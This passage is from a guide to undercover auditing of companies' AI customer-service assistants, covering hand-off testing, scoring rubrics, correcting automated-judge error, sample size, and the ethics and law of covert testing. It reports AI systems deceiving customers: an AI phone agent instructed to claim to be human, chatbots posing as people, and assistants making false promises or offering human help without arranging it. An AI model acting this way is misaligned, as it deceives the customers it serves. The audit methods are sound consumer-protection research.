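| The time of the request, each reply, any offer of a person, the start of the queue and the employee's arrival | AB 1609 and many service standards set time limits |
| The full text and a screen recording or screenshots | Text alone can omit a "talk to a person" button |
| The app version, greeting, menu options and any named vendor or model | A change may reveal an update |
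| How the conversation ended: connected, appointment made, still waiting, refused, blocked or technical fault | Different outcomes can look alike in a transcript |

The tester also has to stay long enough to see the outcome, which for AB 1609 can mean waiting up to an hour. An auditor who ends every chat after 15 minutes will know that the company missed the first target but not whether an employee would have arrived later.

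### Problems during fieldwork

An update can change an assistant's behavior partway through an audit. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with another researcher's August tests, which used the same 14 opening messages. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. An update may show up as a sudden change in results for all of one company's scripts, or for every company that uses the same vendor. Sending a few fixed messages at the start of each day makes it easier to find the date of the change. The auditor should then report results from before and after that date separately.

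Testers can be blocked openly, such as by a CAPTCHA, or in ways that look like poor service. In the *Broken Gates* scan, two-thirds of the bot-blocking tools were reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background without showing them a puzzle. A blocked tester might see only blank replies, endless loading or a chat button that does nothing. If these failures cluster on one account or internet connection, a person should repeat the test from an ordinary home connection. The auditor should count the result against the company only if the person has the same problem.

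"All our agents are busy" could be the start of a 10-minute wait or a polite way of ending the conversation. Software that stops after a minute of silence will record both as failures. CMS instead leaves providers with repeated long waits out of its compliance rate. Its testers treat more than 15 minutes on hold as a failure to reach the office, and they replace the provider after three such attempts. Under AB 1609, the auditor is looking for waits of that length, so those conversations should stay in the results as "still waiting", with the time at which the tester gave up.

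Some employees or assistants will send the tester elsewhere. CMS's *Appointment Wait Time Guidance*, a later revision, added a separate code for offices that direct callers to an online booking system. An audit of assistants needs a similar code for replies such as "please call us", and the tester should call to see whether anyone answers.

**Bots that pose as people.** A message such as "Hi, I'm Anna, I'll take it from here" does not prove that a human has joined the chat. *INSURE-Dial* (2026) includes the instructions for an AI phone agent that calls insurers for a doctor's office. They begin, "You are a human working as a patient care specialist". They also describe how to recognize a real person, who will usually open with a greeting such as "Thank you for calling". Such a greeting may distinguish a person from an old "press 1" menu, but a language model can produce it too.

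Automated answering is already common enough to affect a phone audit, particularly when a company promises to call back or gives out a direct number. *FEND* (2026) checked 1,000 random calls from an AI calling system. A human answered 48.1% and another AI answered 6.9%, while most of the rest reached voicemail or an answering machine.

After every apparent hand-off, testers should therefore record the time and then ask "Am I talking to a person now?" A false "yes" from a chatbot probably breaches AB 1609. If the answer is evasive, the auditor should record the hand-off as unconfirmed and calculate the hand-off rate with and without such cases.

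## Scoring the conversations and calculating the result

After fieldwork, the auditor has transcripts, screenshots and a log of times. To calculate a failure rate from these records, the auditor needs scoring rules fixed before the first conversation and a way to check the scorers' work.

### A rubric with five stages

| Stage | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized | The assistant responds to the wish for a person, data, reasons or a correction, or asks whether the customer wants it | It sends an article about late fees |
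| Offered a route | It starts the process or gives a specific way to get the thing requested | "I understand how frustrating this is" |
| Route worked | The button, form, phone line or queue does what the assistant said | The phone menu sends the customer back to the chat |
| Arrived in time | The person, data, reasons or correction arrives by the deadline set for the audit | The queue is still running when the limit passes |
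| Content adequate | The employee can deal with the fee, or the copy of the data includes the facts the tester planted | The employee can only read out the fee policy |

A coder checks the stages in order and stops at the first failure. The auditor then reports how many conversations passed each stage as a share of all conversations, including those that failed earlier. Otherwise, a company that offered a person to only one customer in ten, but always connected that customer promptly, would score 100% for timeliness. Coders record the legal mark separately.

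Some mistakes can happen at any stage and need their own codes. A false promise is a false statement that something has happened or will happen, such as "I've opened a dispute for you." The coder can assign this code only after the tester has gone back to check. Wrong information about rights includes telling an EU customer that she must use the company's own form to request her data. A demand for needless data means asking for information that cannot help with the request, such as asking a logged-in customer for a passport photo before explaining how a late fee works. Reasonable identity checks do not count.

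These codes matter because an assistant can do well on general quality and still do harm. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new support assistant at Airbnb. One development version passed the checks on correctness and use of sources but failed an internal risk review, so the company held back the wider release. In later tests, classifiers flagged false promises in 1.2% of replies from both the old and new systems. At that rate, an audit of a few hundred replies would find only a handful, too few to compare companies. The auditor should report the count and publish the transcripts.

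### Offers of a human and actual hand-offs

The Airbnb study also shows why an auditor has to code what the assistant writes separately from what happens next. The old system used one model to decide what to do and to write the reply. It could write "an agent can help" without having decided to transfer anyone. In the new system, one model makes the decision and a smaller one writes the reply. Airbnb randomly assigned 1,328 users to the old system and 1,346 to the new one:

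| Measure | Old system | New system | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies sending the user to a human after the user asked | 5.60% | 3.08% | −4.1 to −0.9 points |
| Replies offering to connect the user to a human | 9.56% | 2.49% | −8.1 to −5.8 points |
| Actual hand-offs | 8.56% | 8.20% | Not given |

The hand-off rate barely changed, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that Airbnb's new system was not keeping people from human help. Anyone who scored only the replies would have concluded that Airbnb had made its staff much harder to reach.

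That reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. If the hand-off rate is a share of users, a test of this size could not rule out a fall of about 2.5 percentage points or a rise of about 1.7. Airbnb also sends some safety-related conversations to staff whether or not the user asks, so the total could have stayed steady even if fewer people who asked for a human reached one. An auditor can check this directly, because the testers know which conversations contained a request.

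*SCOPE*, which turns written policies into small programs that check transcripts, has a stricter test for whether an assistant "escalated". In one program it generated, a reply counts if it transfers the customer to a live agent, opens a ticket for a human specialist, says a human will make contact, or links directly to a live chat with a person. A phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page does not count, because the customer still has to do the work of reaching someone.

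An audit can borrow most of this test but should handle two kinds of reply differently. *SCOPE*'s test counts a promise that someone will call as an escalation, because the program reads only the assistant's final reply. In an audit, the promise passes the "offered a route" stage, and the later stages depend on whether someone calls. If the assistant gives a phone number instead, the result depends on what happens when the tester calls it. If an employee answers in time, the customer has reached a person, though less conveniently than through a transfer.

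### Double coding

Two people should independently code a random sample of the transcripts, plus every transcript with a warning code, without seeing the company's name. A third person should settle disagreements. Airbnb's 28 reviewers worked in a similar way, making 2,335 judgments on 1,173 conversations.

The simplest measure of reliability is how often the two coders agree, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose each coder flags 20 of 200 transcripts for a false promise, but only eight transcripts are in both sets. The coders agree on 176 of the 200, or 88%. Two people who each flagged 10% at random would agree 82% of the time, because they would both leave most transcripts unflagged.

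Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.33 suggests the coders do not share a definition of a false promise. They should rewrite the rule and recode the sample before going further.

Running an automated judge (a language model that labels transcripts according to the rubric) several times does not replace a second coder, because a judge that mislabels a transcript will usually mislabel it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, ten verdicts from the same model on the same item carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

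### Checking an automated judge

A judge can label thousands of transcripts cheaply, but its accuracy depends heavily on the question. *SCOPE* includes a test of 286 customer-support dialogues in which the judge must decide whether the assistant escalated exactly when it should have, which is once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. About half the correct answers are "true", so guessing would score around 50%.

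| Judge | One prompt with the whole policy | Policy split into narrow questions by *SCOPE* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, no reasoning | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 66% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, no reasoning | 69% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 78% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 89% | Not tested |

Newer models probably do better, but the gain from splitting the policy is a good reason to ask a judge about one stage of the rubric at a time. Asking this way may also make the verdicts more consistent. On a different task in the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five runs on 37% of items, compared with 5% to 7% for two cheaper models answering narrow questions.

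Narrow questions also make it possible to hide the customer's messages from the judge. The assistant's replies are enough to decide whether it offered to connect the customer with a person, and hiding the customer's request prevents it from biasing the judge towards finding an offer.

To measure the judge's errors, people label a set of transcripts without seeing its verdicts. Suppose they find 200 conversations in which the assistant offered a person and 200 in which it didn't. The judge marks 180 of the first group correctly, for a sensitivity of 0.90, and 170 of the second, for a specificity of 0.85. The auditor should choose these transcripts at random, because picking them by the judge's verdicts would distort both figures.

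Now suppose the judge marks an offer in 55% of all the implicit conversations. Some of those marks are wrong and some real offers are missing. If the true rate is *t*, the judge should mark 0.90 × *t* correctly and 0.15 × (1 − *t*) by mistake. Setting the total equal to 0.55 and solving for *t* gives the general correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

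Here the corrected rate is (0.55 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.75, or 53.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which dates from 1978 and was first used for imperfect medical tests. The correction is small because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out at this rate. On average, they would cancel out exactly if the true rate were 60%. The judge overstates lower rates and understates higher ones, so it makes good and bad assistants look more alike than they are.

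The correction also adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a weaker judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 marks 30% of cases. Even with unlimited test conversations, the auditor would need about 200 human-labeled conversations to get an interval narrower than 10 points.

The problem is more serious if the judge's error rates differ between groups. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used automated judges to compare two language models' answers to exam questions. He measured each judge's performance by the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In biology, one judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers but only 0.18 on the other's. Applying the same error rates to both models can reverse the result. In one of Fiedler's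 comparisons, it made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

An auditor should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for explicit, implicit and control conversations, and for each major vendor's assistant. A judge could easily mistake a polite closing line, such as "We're always here to help", for an offer of a person. If one vendor's assistant ends every chat that way, it would appear to offer customers a person far more often than it does.

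### How many assistants and how many conversations

Ten conversations with one bank's assistant involve the same instructions, tools and staff, so they provide less information about the industry than one conversation with each of ten banks' assistants. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between assistants rather than between repeated conversations with the same one. If every assistant always behaved in its own fixed way, ρ would be 1 and repeat conversations would add no information.

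The cost in precision follows from a short calculation. Score each conversation 1 or 0 and call the variance of a single result *v*. The sum of *m* independent results has variance *mv*. If the results come from the same assistant, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ*v*, so the variance becomes *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. The part in brackets is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

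Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective number, meaning how many fully independent conversations would be equally informative. If companies have slightly different numbers of conversations, using the average for *m* is a reasonable approximation, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). With ρ = 0.4, the options look like this:

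| Assistants | Conversations with each | Total | Design effect | Effective number | 95% margin at a rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 4.6 | 130 | ±8.6 points |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 2.6 | 231 | ±6.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.6 | 385 | ±5.0 points |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 1.0 | 600 | ±4.0 points |

Adding companies narrows the margin of error far more than adding conversations. However many times testers contact the same 60 assistants, the results can't be more precise than those from 150 independent conversations (60 divided by 0.4), which have a margin of error of about ±8 points.

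The value of 0.4 is an assumption that the auditor should replace with an estimate from a pilot. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had AI agents attempt the same questions many times and measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on one set of tasks. Their clusters were questions, not companies, so the range is only a rough guide. If ρ were 0.7, the margin for 120 assistants with five conversations each would grow from ±6.5 to ±7.8 points.

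Ignoring clustering can make a study look several times larger than it is. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models mention in their answers, ran each of 120 prompts 20 times to collect 2,400 responses. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.258, but that was enough to make the 2,400 responses equivalent to 407 independent ones.

Companies that share a vendor may form larger clusters. If 120 companies use 15 vendors' systems and the vendor largely determines the result, the effective sample size could be much closer to 15 than to 120. The auditor should then calculate one interval clustered by company and another clustered by vendor, and report the wider one.

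CMS can use much smaller samples in its surveys of doctors' offices and aim for a margin of ±5 points because it expects 90% of offices to comply, and estimates of rates near 100% vary less than estimates of rates near 50%. It also counts each provider once and, when a list is short, samples more than half of it.

### A worked example

Suppose an audit covers 120 companies and uses the late-fee scripts. In each of five rounds, every company's assistant receives one explicit, one implicit and one control conversation, making 600 of each type. The main outcome is whether the assistant offers or starts a hand-off before the tester's final scripted message. The judge has the error rates from the earlier example, which here are the same for all three types.

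| | Explicit | Implicit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Judge marked an offer or transfer | 480 (80.0%) | 330 (55.0%) | 120 (20.0%) |
| Rate after correcting for judge error | 86.7% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| 95% interval | 78% to 95% | 44% to 63% | 0% to 16% |

The correction changes the control rate most. About 70% of the apparent offers to control customers (84 of 120) were probably the judge's mistakes.

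The intervals combine the uncertainty in the conversations with the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In Lee and colleagues' basic formula, *p* is the observed rate, *t* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, while *a* and *b* are the numbers of human-labeled transcripts with and without an offer:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*a* + (1 − *t*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*b*] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

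The auditor should use the effective number, 231, for *n*, because using 600 would make the result look more precise than it is. This correction widens the margin for the implicit conversations from ±6.4 to ±9.6 points.

Resampling can produce similar intervals without assuming a value for ρ. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, uses this method. The researchers drew 10,000 random samples of whole papers, with replacement. For each sample, they redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. An auditor would draw whole companies instead, keeping each company's conversations together.

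To compare two types of conversation, the auditor subtracts one rate from the other within each company and then averages the 120 differences. Every company received all three types, so a company that rarely transfers anyone lowers all three rates, and the subtraction largely removes that effect. If the differences have a standard deviation of 36 points, the margin before the judge correction is ±6.4 points, compared with ±8.2 if the auditor treats the two sets of conversations as unrelated.

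| Comparison | Observed difference | Corrected difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit minus implicit | 25 points | 33 points | 24 to 42 |
| Implicit minus control | 35 points | 47 points | 37 to 56 |

Customers who hinted received an offer far more often than those who only asked how the fee worked, but much less often than those who asked plainly.

This conclusion depends on the judge being equally accurate for all three types of conversation. If its specificity were 0.95 for the control conversations, the corrected control rate would be 17.6%, and the difference between implicit and control would shrink from 47 points to 36. The conclusion would still hold, but the same error might erase a smaller difference.

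Actual hand-offs can be counted without a judge, because the testers recorded when a person arrived. Suppose an employee joined within 15 minutes in 312 of the explicit conversations (52%) and, after hints alone, in 210 of the implicit ones (35%). The control customers turned down any offer, so they have no comparable figure. A fair headline would be "Assistants offered a person to 87% of customers who asked plainly and 53% of those who hinted, but only 52% and 35% reached one within 15 minutes." The intervals and the control rate belong in the next sentence.

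### Results for individual companies

The average conceals large differences between companies. In the invented audit, the judge's marks for the implicit conversations might look like this:

| Implicit conversations with an offer, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 19 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 29 |

Five conversations per company are too few to justify publishing the 29 companies with perfect scores as a list of the best. A company that misses 45% of hints still has about a 5% chance of getting all five right. The correction for judge error adjusts an average, so it cannot show which verdicts were wrong. The auditor should have people read every transcript from a company before reporting a result for it.

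More conversations help, though less than many readers would expect. Suppose the auditor returns to one company for 30 implicit conversations and finds no failures. If the company's true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is 9.5%, so the company could still be failing almost one customer in ten. Dividing three by the number of conversations gives a quick approximation of this upper bound, in this case 10%.

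In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works through the same problem for AI safety tests. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at the usual 5% significance level takes 299 clean trials. Kaur also compares how well a clean record fits two possible failure rates. Thirty clean conversations are about five times as likely if a company fails 5% of customers as if it fails 10%, which is fairly useful evidence, but only about 1.4 times as likely at 1% as at 2%. These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which may not be true of 30 chats on the same afternoon.

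Rare but serious failures therefore need different evidence. If an assistant reveals one customer's data to another and the tester can reproduce the leak, the auditor has shown that it is possible, however many other conversations are clean.

Testing many companies at once creates a risk of false alarms. If 120 companies all exactly meet a standard and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, about six will appear to fall short by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two ways to limit this risk. Holm's method requires the strongest result to have a p-value below 0.05/120, the next below 0.05/119, and so on. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, so it is the better choice when the auditor plans to name companies. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of flagged companies that are false alarms,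 which makes it better for deciding which companies to test further.

### Preregistration and missing conversations

An auditor who chooses the outcome after seeing the data could accurately describe the invented audit as either an 87% success or a 65% failure. To prevent this, the auditor should register a dated plan with an independent archive before contacting any company, and keep it private until fieldwork ends so that companies cannot prepare. The plan should include the main outcome, comparisons, scripts, rubric, sample size and exclusion rules. It should also fix the judge's model version and instructions, because a change of judge halfway through could look like a change in the assistants. The auditor can still report unexpected findings but should label them as such.

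Auditors also need a rule for missing conversations. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, since a real user would have received nothing. An audit should do the same when the company's system fails, but not when the fault is on the tester's side.

Sometimes nobody can tell who was at fault. Suppose this was true of 30 of the 270 implicit conversations without an offer. Leaving them out would raise the observed rate from 55.0% to 57.9% (330 of 570). If all 30 would have led to an offer, the rate would be 60.0%. Publishing the range, 55% to 60%, shows readers that the missing cases make little difference here. They would matter more if most came from one type of conversation, perhaps because a company's security system blocked accounts that kept asking for a person.

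### When to name companies

The best precedent for naming companies comes from research on hiring. Economists sent up to 1,000 fictitious job applications to each of 108 large US employers, about 84,000 in all, and compared how often the employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black and white names. A draft of *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) graded 97 of the employers but withheld their names until after peer review. The later version (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named them.

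Even with that much data, the researchers sorted the 97 employers into a few broad grades as well as ranking them individually. Their grading rule separated two employers only if there was at least an 80% chance that one was truly worse than the other. The main analysis produced three grades, and the researchers expected it to put 3.9% of pairs in the wrong order. The average racial gap was 24% among employers with the worst grade and 3% among those with the best. The researchers stated that the grades were not a legal assessment.

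Few audits of assistants will have close to 1,000 conversations per company. An auditor with five per company should publish only industry-wide results. With 30 or more, spread over different days, naming a company may be justified if its result is far from the standard and remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If 15 of 30 conversations fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. That is enough to show a serious problem, but not to rank the company against another with 12 failures. The company should also see the transcripts before publication, since it may be able to show that an outage or a tester's mistake caused the failures.

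Auditors need less data to report a single event than to estimate how often it happens. If a bank's chatbot tells a tester that it is human, the auditor can name the bank and publish the transcript, as long as the report does not imply that this happens often.

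## Ethics and legal limits of testing under cover

Even if an audit's results are accurate, the auditor may have been wrong to deceive people to get them. A tester who poses as an ordinary customer misleads the company about why she is writing. If the assistant transfers her to a person, she also takes up the time of an employee who never agreed to be in a study.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

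Secrecy probably matters more when testing assistants than when testing most services. A pharmacy that expects a test can remind its staff to be careful, but a company can rewrite its assistant's instructions that evening and restore the old ones afterwards. The public also has an interest in knowing whether companies obey the law, and governments have long used undercover tests to find out. Times Higher Education's *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary* traces the practice to an audit of discrimination that the UK Parliament carried out in the late 1960s.

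The main objection is that nobody at the company has consented. Employees spend time on a customer who doesn't need help, and Madson and colleagues warn that staff who learn of the test may see it as surveillance or punishment. For *Subjects and Scholars’ Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* (2018), Desposato surveyed scholars and members of the public about two hypothetical experiments. Both groups reacted negatively to deception and the lack of consent.

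Crabtree and Dhima argue in *Auditing ethics* that anyone who objects to an audit should also weigh what other methods could find. For AI assistants, the obvious alternative is the company's own logs. A regulator that can demand those logs, even incomplete ones, has less reason to deceive than a university that can't.

Some designs need less deception. *Advantages, challenges and limitations of audit experiments with constituents* describes a British study in which politicians' actual constituents wrote to them expressing their own opinions. An auditor could recruit customers who have actually been charged a late fee and want to know why. The company would be unaware only that it was being studied. However, companies would be harder to compare because the customers' bills would differ.

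Another option is a vague warning. For *The Quality of Counseling for Headache OTC Medications in German Community Pharmacies*, researchers wrote to every selected pharmacy beforehand to explain the study, but gave only the year of the visits, 2020, and did not describe the scenarios. That might work less well for assistants, because a company could leave its best settings on all year. Its customers would benefit, but the audit would no longer show how the company normally treats them.

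### When ethics boards waive consent

At US universities, an institutional review board (IRB) decides whether researchers may study people without their consent. UCSF's *Waiving Informed Consent* refers to five criteria for waiving consent in studies of minimal risk (roughly the risk of everyday life). CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations* reproduces an older version of the rule, which had all of these criteria except the one about identifiable information.

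| Condition for a waiver | How an assistant audit can meet it |
|---|---|
| The study involves no more than minimal risk | Employees handle a short, ordinary query, and the auditor does not report on them individually |
| The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver | Asking employees for consent would reveal the test |
| If the study uses identifiable information, it could not practicably do without it | The auditor rarely needs employees' names and can remove them |
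| The waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare | Testers do not threaten, abuse or frighten anyone |
| Participants receive an explanation afterwards, where appropriate | The auditor informs the company and asks it to tell its staff |

Ethics boards sometimes waive consent for undercover tests. For *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, two ethics committees allowed actors to pose as patients with tuberculosis without the doctors' consent. The committees judged the risk to be minimal, and asking for consent would have made the actors easier to spot because the doctors saw each other regularly at professional meetings.

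An audit needs a waiver only if it studies people. US rules define a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information, for instance by interacting with them, according to Simmons University's *Key Changes in the Revised Common Rule* (2019). A chatbot clearly doesn't qualify, but an employee who takes over the chat could, depending on what the auditor records. The fact that a person joined after nine minutes is information about the company, while a score for the employee's politeness is information about her. Whether she has the power to waive a fee falls between the two. The auditor should describe the hand-offs to the review board and let it decide, since an application that mentions only a chatbot would leave out the people most affected.

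Consumer groups and journalists often have no such board. They can still apply the five conditions and ask someone outside the project to check their reasoning.

### The Princeton–Radboud study

A 2021 study shows how much trouble an audit can cause even after a review board has looked at it. Researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands wanted to know how websites handled requests for personal data under the GDPR and California's privacy law. They emailed websites to ask about the process, using invented names in many of the emails, but did not request any data.

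Princeton University's *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation* (2021) explains how the researchers chose whom to deceive. They took websites from a list of popular sites and from lists of third-party trackers, then used software to find each site's privacy contact. The software sent nothing if its confidence in the address was low, an email describing the study if its confidence was fairly high, and one or several emails from simulated customers in different places if its confidence was very high.

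One of these customers was "Maya Mishina" of Novosibirsk, Russia, and others supposedly lived in France, Virginia and California. *“Questions About GDPR Data Access Process” Spam from Virginia* (2021), a blog post by a recipient, reproduces the text. The sender asked four questions, such as what information she would have to submit, and stated that she was not making a data request yet. She still expected a reply "without undue delay and at most within one month", citing Article 12 of the GDPR. The California version cited the state's civil code and gave 45 days. Those deadlines apply to actual requests, so the legal duty claimed in the emails almost certainly did not exist.

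Many recipients took the messages for scams or the first step in a lawsuit. The writer of the newsletter Tedium said the message read as if a lawsuit would arrive within months, according to Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021). In *Dealing with Princeton's flawed privacy research*, the owner of a hobby site ranked around 350,000th on the list of popular sites described dreading having to defend it in court. Jeff Kosseff, a professor of cybersecurity law, said in MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* that a friend who ran a nonprofit "was terrified", though California's law does not cover nonprofits. He added that many businesses would pay outside lawyers to draft an answer, and called on Princeton to reimburse some of them.

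The researchers suspended the emails on 15 December 2021. In an exchange preserved by The Mail Archive, the study's leader, Jonathan Mayer, defended the study on the grounds that both privacy laws provide for such inquiries. On 18 December he apologized, took responsibility and made the suspension permanent. He still planned to publish the results, but three days later he announced that the team would delete them, according to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. The team also sent recipients a message identifying the study and telling them to disregard the earlier email. Princeton University later confirmed that the researchers had deleted all the responses by 31 December, so the study produced no findings in return for the recipients' time and legal fees.

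The data might have been poor anyway. The hobby site's owner suspected that many organizations had invented a policy just to answer the email, in which case the researchers would have been measuring the effect of their own email. Mishcon de Reya's *data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* also raised the concern that the study may have made it harder for real people to exercise their rights. A site owner who learns that one such email was fake may ignore the next genuine one.

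### Avoiding the same mistakes

The Princeton software considered a site's rank and available business information to spare those with less capacity, but hobby sites still received the simulated emails. A later study, *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023), was more cautious. It selected 160 popular Android apps and sent data requests only to the 109 developers whose privacy policies mentioned California's law. A developer that promises to honor such requests generally has to do so, whether or not the law covers it. An assistant audit can protect small businesses by testing only companies above AB 1609's revenue threshold, or those that advertise a staffed service department.

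*Lessons in VCR Repair* also avoided asking legal questions and checked that none of its messages could read as a threat. These precautions need not rule out every message that names a right. "I'm using my right under California's AB 1609 to speak to an employee" is a simple request that a covered company can meet in minutes. The tester should send it only where the law applies, and should not add a false deadline or threaten a complaint she doesn't intend to make.

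Princeton's IRB ruled that the study was not human subjects research, because it examined websites' practices and did not ask for personal information. That may have been a defensible reading of the rules, but on a hobby site the organization and the person are the same. *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* made this objection at the time. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) had already warned that many boards focus too narrowly on whether a study counts as human subjects research. However the board classifies a study, auditors should find out who will read each message and how it could harm them.

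Auditors should also watch how people react. Website owners were publicly discussing the Princeton emails as likely spam in April 2021, eight months before the study stopped. A small pilot, followed by a search for complaints, might have prevented most of the harm.

### Limiting the burden on staff

In the hypothetical audit of 120 companies, testers ask for a person, or hint at wanting one, in ten conversations per company. If all ten reached an employee and each took three minutes, the audit would use half an hour of each company's staff time, or 60 hours in total. A national bank would hardly notice the half hour, but a shop owner who answers the chat between customers might.

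Once an employee joins, the tester only needs to confirm that she has reached a person and, if the rubric requires it, ask whether they can deal with the fee. She should then thank them and leave. *Secret shopper studies* recommends short call scripts for the same reason, and advises researchers never to book real medical appointments. Testers should answer promised callbacks and end them quickly. The auditor can also check a random sample of callbacks and cancel the rest.

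Some hand-off tests have to take place at peak hours, but the auditor can keep these to a minimum and run tests that don't need staff, such as requests for data, at quiet times. Testing should stop during an outage or a storm so that real customers can get through.

The audit should exclude emergency numbers, crisis lines and medical triage services, and testers should never fake a crisis on any other live line. If a tester claims to be suicidal, an employee may be badly shaken and may call the police, and emergency workers may be diverted from someone in danger. To test how an assistant handles such messages, the auditor should get the company's permission to use a copy not connected to staff or emergency services.

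Butler and Desposato (2022), in *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, suggest that researchers donate time or money to the communities their audits affect, and register the donation in advance. A donation to a consumer advice charity that increased with the number of conversations would discourage auditors from running more than they need, whereas paying a large bank for half an hour of staff time would achieve little.

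### Identities, accounts and personal data

Some audits can use invented customers. *Let My Data Go* used two invented people because a web search for the researchers' own names would have revealed their profession. The researchers considered recruiting students, but discussions with IRB staff convinced them that approval would be nearly impossible. They also searched for each invented name to make sure it did not belong to a real person, living or dead. A company may still have duties to a customer who uses an invented name. *Lessons in VCR Repair* points out that California's privacy law protects residents "however identified", so a resident can use a pseudonym.

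Banks, however, have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, so audits of their assistants need real testers with real accounts. The testers must give informed consent, since the transcripts may reveal their finances and the bank may close their accounts. Opening an account for the study is safer than using the one that receives a tester's salary. Testers should also be able to read their transcripts before anyone else does, and to withdraw.

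If an assistant reveals another customer's details, the tester should stop at once and not ask for more to see how far the leak goes. The auditor should restrict access to the transcript and tell the company the same day. Tests that impersonate someone require that person's consent.

### The law in the United States

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes fraud as an underexamined legal risk for this kind of research. To prove federal wire fraud, prosecutors must show a material deception, an intent to defraud, an interstate communication, and a scheme that would deprive the victim of money or property if it succeeded. A tester who wants to know how long customers wait hardly fits that description. But the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property, so an auditor cannot rely on having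 made no money as a defense.

Court rulings on undercover journalism offer auditors some reassurance. In *Desnick v. ABC*, a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against a television network partly because its investigators' only scheme was to expose bad practices. Other courts have been less sympathetic, particularly when someone used a fake identity card. Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to use no more deception than they need, pay the usual price for any service, and obtain nothing of value. If a company waives a tester's $9 late fee, the auditor should offer to pay it when the study ends.

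The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, has become less of a threat to testers since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Supreme Court held that people do not violate the Act merely by using access they already have for a purpose the owner dislikes. A tester who logs in to her own account should therefore be fairly safe. Bypassing a CAPTCHA is riskier because copyright law separately restricts breaking technical protections.

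Automated testing often breaches a company's terms of service. Xiao and colleagues note that the company can typically recover little or nothing in damages unless the research seriously harmed its website. The company is more likely to block the researchers' accounts, and the researchers have little right to get them back.

No general US law protects researchers who test companies under cover. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but checking whether a chatbot transfers customers is probably not security research, and companies can still sue. One federal court recognized a free-speech interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to target websites", but it is unclear how much protection that provides. A graduate student on a visa has far more to lose from an accusation of fraud than a tenured professor,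 so the auditor should get legal advice before assigning accounts to testers.

### The law in the European Union

In the EU, fraud is mainly a matter of national law. Germany's offense, for example, requires a financial loss and an intent to gain unlawfully, and a careful audit should involve neither. The preamble to Directive 2013/40, the EU's law on attacks against computer systems, indicates that breaking terms of service should not by itself be a crime. A company can still close the auditor's account or sue for breach of contract.

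The Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers access to certain data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it does not authorize them to pose as a bank's customers.

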